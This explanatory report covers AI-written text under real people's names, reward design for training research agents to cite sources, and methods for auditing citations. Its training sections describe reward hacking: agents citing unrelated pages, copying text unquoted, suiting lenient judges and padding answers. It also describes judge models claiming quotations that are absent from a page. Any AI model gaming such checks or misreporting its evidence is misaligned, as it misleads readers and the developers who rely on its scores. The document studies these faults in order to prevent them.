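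Waugh (2026) reports in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* that AI-written articles kept appearing under Ben Touati's name in the days after he lost his job at ClickOut Media. The articles later carried someone else's name.

In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant with tens of millions of users, launched Expert Review, a paid feature that gave subscribers AI-generated comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers, without asking those writers. The journalist Julia Angwin found out from another reporter's article and sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in March 2026. According to her *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the tool displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and put her name beside suggestions such as "Sharpen the opening". Other names included Stephen King and Kara Swisher, whom Rosenbaum's book also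 misquoted.

Grammarly labeled its longer suggestions as "inspired" by the expert, so some users will have understood that Angwin had not read their essays. She alleges that Grammarly designed the tool to make them think she had. Her main claims may not depend on this, because neither law she relies on, as she describes it, requires that anyone was fooled. She says California's common law requires showing that a company used someone's identity to its own advantage, without consent, and caused injury, and New York law requires written consent before a business uses a living person's name for advertising or trade.

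The plaintiff in the Grammarly lawsuit proposes to represent everyone in the United States whose name the AI tool used without consent, a group she estimates to include at least hundreds of people. Some of the academics on the list were dead, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, and the New York rule would not cover them.

Grammarly withdrew the feature around the time of the lawsuit. In a statement quoted in Julia Angwin's newsletter, Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the legal claims were "without merit". Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York.

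Whatever the court decides, Grammarly's tool attributed advice to people who never gave it. An agent using Angwin's approach to investigative writing can cite her published work on the subject. If it has only a general impression of how she might edit a draft, the advice is the agent's own and should not carry her name.

### AI-written columns under a real name

Editors disagree about cases where a real person holds the opinion and agrees to the byline, but AI wrote much of the text.

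In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal published a column by Druckenmiller that criticized the US Treasury's plan to buy back bonds. When readers suspected he had used AI, he replied "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator for sums. He denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. He also thought the matter irrelevant, saying, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended him on the grounds that what matters is whether a column reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it.

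The Financial Times had taken a stricter view earlier that month. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, had used AI to condense a longer draft of his column before submitting it. The paper kept the column online but added a note that its code prohibits AI in the writing process.

The Sydney Morning Herald went further in June and removed an article by Cath Ellis, a professor who studies academic integrity. She had uploaded 40,000 words of her own work to Copilot, which summarized it and helped produce the early drafts. She said the article was written "with AI", not by it, and her university called this use appropriate. Luke McIlveen, the Herald's executive editor, said that AI "cannot be used to write stories for publication". Ellis would probably have passed Gigot's test, since the argument was hers and she is an authority on the subject.

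The editors disagree about what a column's byline means. If it means only that the named person holds the view and will answer for it, an AI draft is no worse than a speechwriter's. But if it also means that the person chose the words, the column is more like a long quotation, and readers who judge Druckenmiller's thinking by the phrasing are partly judging a model's thinking.

The Journal has a good case on authorship, since Druckenmiller evidently read the text closely enough to reject parts of it and nobody has attributed words to him against his will. Its case for not telling readers about the use of AI is weaker. Readers can't decide whether that use is relevant if they don't know about it, and the Financial Times showed that a short note is enough.

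Gigot's defence also relies on the Journal having known Druckenmiller for years, which no editor could have said of Margaux Blanchard. If a newspaper's only test for an opinion is whether it is genuine, the newspaper has to be even more certain whose opinion it is.

Rules on lighter uses vary just as much. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles after their author admitted using ChatGPT for tasks such as proofreading and improving her phrasing, although Crikey had never sent her its guidelines. Are Media, which publishes Marie Claire Australia, allows its reporters to refine their wording with AI. An agent helping someone with a column should look up the outlet's rule first and tell the person what it is. The person should read every sentence before submitting the column.

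### What the agent itself should do

An agent should never invent a speaker, and that includes blending several people into one. A writer for the Toronto magazine The Grind tried to excuse people and restaurants that didn't exist as "fictional composites". Global Work and Travel similarly said that comments from "Jessie Chambers", a supposed travel writer, represented the combined experience of its staff. But readers can't tell which employee knew what, and they can't ask Jessie Chambers to confirm the comments because she doesn't exist. The company could have quoted a named employee or spoken in its own name. An agent may use a hypothetical person to explain something if it labels them as hypothetical. If it needs an expert's view and can't find one, it should say so.

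An AI agent should not answer a journalist's request as though it were a human expert. An agent with an email account and instructions to win links for a website could write a fake expert's biography, generate the portrait and send the comments without anyone at the company closely checking its work. An agent may help a real expert draft a reply, as long as the expert approves the final wording and is available for a follow-up call.

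When an agent contacts a source, it should say in its first message that it is an AI and name the person or organization it works for. People may speak differently to a program than to a reporter, and they need to know who is responsible if it misquotes them. For example, it could write, "I am an AI agent researching bus safety for Northern Wire. An editor will read your reply, and you can ask to speak to her instead." Some people will ignore a message like this, but those who reply will know who they are talking to.

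A text that an agent wrote should carry the byline of the organization or person who takes responsibility for it, with a plain statement of what the AI did. If the byline names a person, that person must have read the text and agreed to sign it.

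## Training agents to cite faithfully

Training can teach an agent to make fewer errors for checks to catch, but the developer first needs a way to score citations automatically, many thousands of times.

### What developers ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Its defaults cover honesty and factuality, among much else, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) have released tests of how well models follow it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing serious harm to users and others among its needs, along with protecting itself from legal and reputational harm, and an invented quotation can cause both kinds of harm.

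A norm of honesty clearly rules out inventing a quotation. It gives much less guidance on a sentence like Claude Opus 5's advice on aspirin in pregnancy, where the quotation supported the dose but not the starting week. In training, that sentence needs a score, so someone must decide whether to penalize an unsupported detail more or less than a missing citation. The agent learns from that decision, regardless of the written norm.

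### From human raters to judge models

In 2021 OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations to back its answers. It learned partly from people who compared pairs of answers. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, also learned from human ratings and supported its answers with passages copied word for word from its sources. LongCite, from 2024, learned by imitating example answers with sentence-level citations.

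Human raters can't score answers fast enough for the way developers now train research agents. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an open agent of the same name on about a million of its own answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a judge model scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

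Many open research agents are trained with reinforcement learning but get no reward for citing. For example, in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward an agent at the end of its run for the quality of its answer. They first measured quality by how many words the answer shared with the correct one. But a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one, which is also the weakness of similarity scores for quotations, and a judge model worked much better. An agent rewarded only for its answer gets no extra reward for showing where it found it. This agent could hardly quote a page anyway, because its reading tool returns a small model's brief answer to a question about the page instead of the page's text.

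Shao and colleagues found that none of the earlier open research models they compared produced citations at all.

### The DR Tulu reward, step by step

DR Tulu, first released in November 2025, starts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It first imitated about 16,000 worked examples, most of them written by GPT-5, and then went through reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from a rubric, a list of points that a good answer to the particular question should cover. A smaller part came from citations, which software and a judge model scored like this:

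1. Split the answer into claims, and list the snippets cited for each one.
2. Look up those snippets among the ones the agent retrieved on that run. The share that exist is the validity score, V.
3. Rate support, r. For a claim with citations, the judge reads the cited snippets joined together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
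4. Rate relevance, p. This is 1 if the joined snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets 1.
5. Combine the two ratings for each claim as F = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0, and average F over all the claims.
6. Calculate the citation reward as 0.6 × (average F) + 0.4 × V.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and cites five different snippets, one of which doesn't exist.

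| Claims | r | p | F for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with full support, or with no need of a citation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 with partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1 citing the nonexistent snippet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 that needs a citation and has none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average F is 7/10, or 0.7, and four of the five snippets are valid, so the reward is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74.

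This formula penalizes unsupported details only slightly, though they were the most common fault in the clinical test of guideline quotations. If one of the fully supported claims gained such a detail and dropped to partial support, F for that claim would fall by a third, but the whole reward would fall by only 0.02.

The agent can't earn credit by citing a page it never retrieved, because the program looks only at snippets from the same run. But the agent can still write a claim from memory and attach a retrieved snippet that happens to agree with it. The reward therefore encourages correct citations but doesn't ensure that they are faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

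### A version with more terms

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward for another agent built on Qwen3-8B. Their main change was to collect evidence on a topic first and then write the question and rubric together from it, rather than start with a question and ask a model what a good answer would contain.

They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but replaced V with a longer formula:

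V × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n).

Here m is the share of cited claims that are long enough to mean something, d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and n is the number of different valid citations divided by six, capped at 1. With four valid citations out of five, this comes to at most 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.133), or about 0.75. The ten-claim answer would therefore earn at most about 0.72, compared with 0.74 from DR Tulu's formula.

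The table gives citation precision and recall on ScholarQA, a test that asks for cited answers to science questions.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools, before training | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu after imitating examples | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepRubric after imitating examples | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |
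| GPT-5 with search | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA (uses Claude Sonnet) | 92.4% | 81.2% |

The fairest baseline for each trained agent is the same agent just before reinforcement learning. Over that baseline, DR Tulu gained 25 points in precision and 20 in recall, and DeepRubric gained 8 and 11. The commercial products in the table are old, and some of them cited only web addresses, so the graders had to download whole pages instead of using snippets.

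DeepRubric gained less from reinforcement learning because its citations were already better when that stage began. It had first been trained to imitate only 200 examples written by GPT-5.1, and these seem to have improved its citations more than the reinforcement learning did. The size of that first improvement is uncertain because the untrained model's scores come from DR Tulu's setup, which searched a different index of papers. Still, a developer with a small budget should probably try training on a few hundred good examples before building a reward.

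It is also unclear how much of DR Tulu's gain came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues trained two versions of the model from step 650 onward, one with the citation reward and one without it. At step 1,300, the two versions scored 86.4 and 86.7 on ScholarQA, where citation precision and recall make up half the score. They concluded that the rubric drove the improvement. The experiment can't show what the citation reward contributed during the first 650 steps, because both versions had already trained with it.

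### Rewarding a connected chain of evidence

An agent can support each sentence separately and still fail to show how the sentences lead to its answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang team behind the clinical test) designed a reward to prevent this. Their agents answer puzzle-like questions that have one short answer but take several steps to solve.

Imagine a question asking which composer came from the same town as the engineer of a certain bridge and wrote an opera that opened in 1890. Before training, a model splits it into simple statements:

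1. The engineer designed the bridge.
2. The engineer came from the town.
3. The composer came from the town.
4. The composer wrote the opera.
5. The opera opened in 1890.

After the agent answers, a judge model checks whether the answer names the engineer, the town, the composer and the opera. It sets aside any statement with a missing name, then checks whether the pages the agent cited support each remaining statement. Finally, a program starts from the composer and follows the supported statements from name to name, keeping only the statements it can reach.

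Suppose the agent names everyone correctly and cites support for everything except statement 3. The program can connect the composer to the opera, and the opera to its opening date. But statement 3 was the only link between the composer and the town, so statements 1 and 2 don't count either. The agent scores 2/5, or 0.4.

That score is only a bonus for a correct answer. The full reward is

0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × (score / best score in the group),

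where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the group is the agent's eight attempts at the question. If the best attempt scored 0.8, this one earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A correct answer with no citations earns 0.7, while a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent cites it. When Zhang and colleagues gave the bonus to wrong answers too, the agent became much less accurate.

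Averaged over four search tests, the new reward raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points for a small model and 2.6 for a larger one, compared with training the same models on correct answers alone. The gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points when the agents had twice as much room to work. Accuracy here means finding the right answer, so these figures don't measure how well the agents cited.

The best evidence on citations comes from a set of questions that all three versions of the larger model could solve. The questions had about ten statements each on average.

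| Version of the agent | Pages cited | Statements supported | Statements also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Rewarded for connected evidence too | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding the agent only for correct answers made its evidence worse. Zhang and colleagues saw it learn to work from the last few clues in a question and skip the rest, which often gave the right answer. Adding a citation bonus more than reversed the decline, but about half the statements still had no connected support. The bonus also trained the agent to raise the same measure used to report this improvement, so an independent measure might show a smaller one.

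### Learning to find the paper a passage cites

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier step, finding the right source. The researchers took sentences from computer science papers, hid the citation in each, and trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find the missing paper using an academic search engine. The model had five actions per sentence to search, read and choose. The reward was 1 for choosing the paper the author had cited and 0 for choosing any other.

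After training on just 350 sentences, the model got 59.8% of 299 test sentences from later papers right, up from 49.4%. Its score on biomedical sentences, a field it had not trained on, rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. Larger models without this training still did better on the main test, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring 63.7% and Google's Gemma 4 31B scoring 72.0%. Most of the improvement came from better searching. The trained model's searches returned the right paper 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%, but it was only slightly better at recognizing that paper in the results.

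No judge model sets this reward, so the agent can't increase it by appealing to a judge's preferences. It also can't invent a paper, because the software only lets it choose from search results. But Choi and colleagues treat the citing author's choice as correct, and authors often misreport their sources, as Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. A model trained on papers about lichens would get the full reward for crediting the 8% figure to Larson wherever the author had done so, and none for tracing it to Ahmadjian or finding a better source than the author did. The training teaches a model to search the way authors cite, which is useful for listing candidates. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that whether a candidate supports the claim is a separate question.

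They had no comparison with a model that simply imitated successful searches, so imitation might have worked as well here too.

### Gaming that researchers have reported

An agent in training learns to do whatever raises its score, whether or not the developer meant to reward it. In the clearest report of this, Zhang and colleagues removed the step that connects statements to the answer, and the agent learned to find people and places that fitted individual statements but were unrelated to its answer. In the bridge example, it might cite a page about a different opera that also opened in 1890. Accuracy on GAIA, one of the four search tests, fell from 50.2% to 44.0%.

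Near-copying is less well documented. Shao and colleagues say that an agent can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word. They say their system can detect this copying and add a penalty for it to the rubric, but they don't report how often it occurred. They did show such a penalty working on a different fault. When they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code, and fewer did after the rubric penalized it.

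DeepRubric encourages copying by instructing its judge to give the top rating only to statements that are "almost identical" to the relevant parts of the snippet. An agent that follows this incentive will copy sentences from its sources and cite them without quotation marks, as the NPR evaluator found Perplexity doing. Software can check a draft for long runs of words that also appear in its snippets, then either add quotation marks or send the sentence back for rewriting.

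### Gaming that the formulas leave open

The other risks follow from the formulas, or from precautions that developers have taken. None of these papers measures how often agents exploit them.

An agent could cite easy claims and leave hard ones uncited. DeepRubric's formula ignores cited claims with fewer than four words or 18 characters, but "Paris is in France" meets both minimums. An agent could also pad its answer with sentences that need no citation. In the ten-claim example, adding ten such sentences would raise the average F from 0.7 to 0.85 and the reward from 0.74 to 0.83 without improving any citations.

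Conclusions are the most worrying sentences to leave uncited. DeepRubric's judge may excuse a sentence from needing a citation if it summarizes claims that already have one, and Singha Roy and colleagues found overstatement in such sentences. A sample answer from DR Tulu about a human gene variant puts its main conclusion, about how the variant causes disease, outside the citation tags. The tags contain simpler facts, such as that a database lists the variant as harmful. One answer doesn't show that the reward caused this, but a reward that excused the conclusion wouldn't discourage leaving it uncited.

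Agents can also raise their reward by over-citing. DR Tulu's judge receives all the snippets for a claim joined together, so one good snippet can make up for several irrelevant ones. If a claim needs a citation and has none, it already scores 0, so attaching any real snippet can only help. A lenient judge might give partial credit, and the extra valid snippet raises V. Zhang and colleagues' judge pools every page cited in the answer, so putting a citation in the wrong place doesn't lower the score. They count at most 20 pages per answer to stop agents from citing pages in bulk, though they don't report that any agent tried.

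If only citations counted, leaving out difficult material would work even better. An agent that deleted the five weaker claims from the ten-claim example would score a perfect 1. Chaganti saw the same trade-off in software that dropped claims after a failed check. The rubric discourages this by rewarding coverage, but it can favor coverage too much over citation quality. In DeepRubric, the rubric counts for half the total reward and citations for a fifth, and an average rubric has seven points. If those points carry equal weight, fully covering one more adds 0.07 to the total, while repairing every citation in an answer that scores 0.72 on citations adds less than 0.06.

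A lenient judge would undermine any of these rewards. DeepRubric's instructions allow full support when the snippet backs "most information" in a statement, the loose definition that Hirsch and colleagues also used. A statement can earn partial support even if a small part of it contradicts the snippet. When Shao and colleagues evaluated DR Tulu on a genetics test, they told the judge to accept a source with only a title available if the title suggested the paper was relevant. The test was not part of DR Tulu's training, but an agent trained under that rule could learn to choose citations based on titles alone.

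Shao and colleagues suspect that their model raised its reward partly by suiting the judge rather than by writing better answers, because the versions with the highest training reward did not always do best on outside tests. The gains on ScholarQA probably don't just reflect one judge's scoring habits, since GPT-4.1-mini scored the training and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the test, though both judges could be lenient in the same way.

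Rubrics based on collected evidence help a judge notice false statements. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible wrong ones. The judge failed to prefer the original in 46 cases when it used these rubrics, and in 99 when it used rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results.

### Training, instructions or software checks

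Instructions are the cheapest of the three and the easiest to change, but they leave many claims poorly supported. The GPT-5 system in the ScholarQA comparison was told to cite all claims from its search results and, partly in capitals, not to invent citations, but its citation recall was only 45.6%. Newer models follow instructions better. Asking for complete quotations helped Opus 5 a good deal in the clinical test, though nearly half of its claims still lacked full support.

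Software works best for anything that has a definite answer. A link checker nearly eliminated dead and invented addresses, and quoting by pointer prevents rewording. DR Tulu's citation reward puts 40% of its weight on teaching the model not to cite nonexistent snippets, but a program could block those citations. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that their agent didn't need rewards for correctly formatted answers and tool calls. Training is more useful for skills a program can't check by itself, such as choosing a passage that supports the whole claim or noticing that a claim needs a source.

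A well-designed procedure can compete with training. Ai2 ScholarQA follows a fixed sequence of steps, collecting all its search results before it writes, and had the best citation scores in the table. But it uses a much stronger model than DR Tulu, so this is not a clean comparison of methods. It also did worse than DR Tulu on tests of general and medical research, where a fixed sequence may suit the questions less well.

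Training is also expensive. DR Tulu's main run lasted 70 days and used about 27,000 hours of processor time. DeepRubric needed about 750 hours, and Zhu and colleagues put its total cost at around $1,700. A team that uses a commercial model may not be able to train it. For most teams, it makes sense to let software block what it can, then improve the instructions, and consider training only if many claims still lack support. A trained agent should keep the software checks, since one in ten citations on ScholarQA still did nothing to support its claim.

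### Does the habit last without a checker?

The trained agents cite better even on new questions, with no judge scoring them as they write. All the test results above come from such questions, after training had ended. DeepRubric was trained with a fixed collection of documents and then tested on the live web, and Choi and colleagues' model kept its advantage in an unfamiliar field.

A model's ability to cite faithfully may fade if training continues with other goals. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward at step 650 because it had stopped helping and was slowing the run down. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because the citations had got worse. They don't say by how much, but Zhu and colleagues list scores for two versions of DR Tulu from the period without the reward. Precision fell from 90.6% at step 1,000 to 88.6% at step 1,900, and recall fell from 76.1% to 73.7%.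 By the end of training, precision was back at 90.5%, but recall was down to 71.6%. The test had only 100 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. Even so, a developer who trains a model to cite and then trains it for something else should measure its citations again afterwards.

A model might cite less carefully when it can tell that nobody will check, and benchmark scores can't show whether it does. To test this directly, researchers could give an agent the same questions twice, once with a notice that software will compare every citation with its source and once with a notice that nobody will, and then check both sets of answers in the same way. If the cited sources supported the agent's claims less often under the second notice, the agent would have learned to satisfy a checker, and its benchmark scores would overstate how well it cites in ordinary use.

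## Auditing citations and correcting errors

An editor who receives a cited report from a research agent rarely has time to read every source, so the fastest checks should come first. Software can compare every quotation with the stored text and look up every reference within minutes, so neither check needs sampling. Deciding whether a source supports a claim is slower and needs a person or a judge model. The editor should do this for a random sample of claims and, separately, for every claim that the conclusions depend on.

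Automatic lookup is better at flagging doubtful references than at determining whether they are real. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), lookup alone matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because of gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore gave the 31,980 references that lookup had not confirmed to a judge model with web search. They counted a real paper with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. They did not recheck the references that lookup had confirmed. Skipping that check had worked on earlier data but failed on this set, so an editor should also open a few of the references that passed.

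*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes human reviewers who check that each source exists, supports its claim, and is on a list of permitted sources. If the reference list is fabricated, they send the work back instead of quietly repairing it. An editor should do the same, because an invented source is evidence about how the agent produced the rest of the report.

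Some agents also run experiments and report their own numbers, which have no outside source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares each of these numbers with the stored results. A number is "traceable" if the results give that value for the same experiment, measure and model. It is "wrong source" if the value appears only for something else, such as a standard deviation that the agent reports as a mean. A simple search for the number would miss that error.

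### What counts as supported

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out the best-known standard in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source passage P with it and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s".

In one example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the passage never gives his age. In a harder example, the passage lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Auditors should agree beforehand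 how much arithmetic and background knowledge to allow, or they will disagree about such cases.

A sentence such as "He was 25 years old" needs the person's name and the occasion added before anyone can check it. Whether "Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true also depends on when it was written. The standard doesn't cover whether the source itself is right, so an editor has to judge that separately.

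*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark, ALCE, that turns a similar idea into two scores for a whole text.

- Citation recall is 1 for a claim if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, support all of it. Otherwise it is 0. The text's score is the average over its claims.
- Citation precision is 1 for a citation if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the claim alone and the other citations still support the claim without it. The text's score is the average over its citations.

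Here is how they apply to four claims about an invented museum:

| Claim | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a glass roof | A: the glass roof | 1 | A: 1 |
| It opened in 1921 and moved in 1958 | B: the opening; C: the move | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| It has 40 rooms | D: the 40 rooms; E: ticket prices | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
| It had 90,000 visitors in 2025, a record | F: the 90,000 visitors, but no record | 0 | F: 0 |

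Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. B and C both count toward precision because they support their claim together, though neither does alone.

Passage F gets no credit, though a reader would find it useful. If the agent deleted that citation, precision would rise to 4/5 and recall would stay the same, so the report would score better but be harder to check. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support. They also found that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they also score fluency and correctness.

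### Real cases, wrong pages

Lawyers often cite a particular page of a court's opinion, so their citations are a good test of whether a judge model reads the cited text or only recognises the subject. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on such citations. Each model received a paragraph of legal writing with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page or case, and had to say whether the citation supported the point and explain its answer.

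The paragraphs came from court opinions and legal briefs. Verma left some citations unchanged and introduced one of three kinds of error into the others. The easiest to detect was a citation to an unrelated case. A citation to the wrong case from among those cited in the same document was harder to detect, and Verma could construct this error only for the opinions. The hardest to detect was a citation to the right case with the wrong page number.

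The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the cases from the same document. But they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages on court opinions and 52% to 83% on briefs. Newer or larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than either of the Claude Sonnet models, though it raised the fewest false alarms. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its catch rate on opinions from 49% to 60%.

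GPT-5's explanations for its misses are the most worrying part, because an editor who read only the explanations would have no reason to doubt them. One paragraph quoted a ruling on a Donald Trump casino as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". The words are on page 364, but Verma had changed the citation to page 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, wrote that the case "explicitly says" something similar, and gave a quotation that is not on the page. In about two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that is not there.

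Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a verbatim check would have caught nearly all of them with very little computation. Software can check the judge's evidence in the same way. Hirsch and colleagues have their judge return the passages that support a sentence, and a program rejects any passage that doesn't appear word for word in the input.

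Verma then gave the models stricter instructions, telling them to look for quoted words on the page, to separate subject from support, and not to write "expressly states" unless the words were there. These are the results on court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter | Sound citations flagged, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
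| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more skeptical overall but not more selective. This conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which flagged three times as many sound citations when given the instructions. It seems too harsh for Opus 4.6, whose detection rate for wrong pages rose 15 percentage points while its false-alarm rate rose one point. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates widened for five of these six models.

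A few of the swapped pages may support the point by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, so the models' true catch rates could be somewhat higher. Swapped page numbers may also differ from the mistakes agents make, and all of these models are several releases old.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave models search tools to look up the cases themselves. GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, and 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was correct in 76% of its flags but found fewer of the errors, 63% compared with GPT-5's 84%. The tools still found more than ten citation errors that human lawyers had made in briefs written before 2022.

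### How well judge models agree with people

Agreement between judge models and people is highest when the evidence is short. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 clinical claims alongside their quotations, and agreement between any two of the three raters (the two people and the judge model) was 89% to 91%. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, Cohen's kappa between the judge and an expert auditor was 0.82. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judge models agreed with human annotators 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the annotator.

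Long research reports are harder to audit. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judge model agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient, finding full support where the researchers did not.

Other judges instead reject too many valid citations. The eight that Leung and colleagues tested caught at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims. These figures come from one report full of planted errors, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary reports.

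Human labels can also be wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found that people and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about partial support. When another person and another model reviewed the disagreements, both agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the first human judge, who sometimes hadn't read the passage carefully.

A judge's strictness can affect the measured error rate more than the agent's performance does. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, scored the same set of answers with five judges and found that the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations, and the strictest accepted only 25% of the claims that people had marked as supported. The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad,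 with one judge passing 60% to 80% of those another had flagged. An editor comparing two agents therefore has to use the same judge and instructions for both. The judge should also see the whole passage, because Goo and colleagues found that showing it only the opening raised the apparent error rate severalfold.

They also propose a way to set the catch rate in advance. The editor collects citations that people have found to be unsupported, and the judge scores how well each one is supported. With n such citations and a target catch rate of c, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1) × c, rounded up. For 99 citations and a target of 90%, this is the 90th lowest score. A person then reviews every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

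A threshold set using past errors works only if new errors resemble them. Goo and colleagues set one using passages picked from elsewhere in the same paper, which are easy to reject. It caught 90% of errors of that kind but only 37% of the harder ones that people had labelled in another collection. An editor should set the threshold using real errors from the agent's own earlier reports.

### From a sample to an error rate

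Suppose an editor checks 100 claims chosen at random and finds 8 unsupported. The best estimate is 8%, but another sample would give a different number. A common formula for the 95% interval, with p as the share found and n as the sample size, is

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n).

With p = 0.08 and n = 100, this gives (0.099 ± 0.057)/1.038, or about 4% to 15%. The editor can say that the agent makes such errors fairly often, but not that it is better than an agent with 12 errors in 100. The same 8% in a sample of 400 would narrow the interval to about 6% to 11%.

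The formula assumes that the claims are independent. Claims in one report often share sources and mistakes, so 100 claims from 50 reports provide more evidence about an agent than 100 claims from two. Claims that the editor picked because they looked doubtful or important don't belong in the calculation.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If an agent's true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 60 claims would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so an error-free sample of that size can't rule out a rate near 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate after an error-free sample is 3 divided by the sample size.

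A judge model can check far more claims than a person, but its flag rate is not the error rate. Suppose it flags 20% of claims, and hand-checking has shown that it catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims. If e is the true error rate, then

0.20 = 0.80 × e + 0.10 × (1 − e),

so e = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. In 1,000 claims there would be about 143 errors. The judge would flag 114 of them, miss 29, and flag 86 sound claims as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

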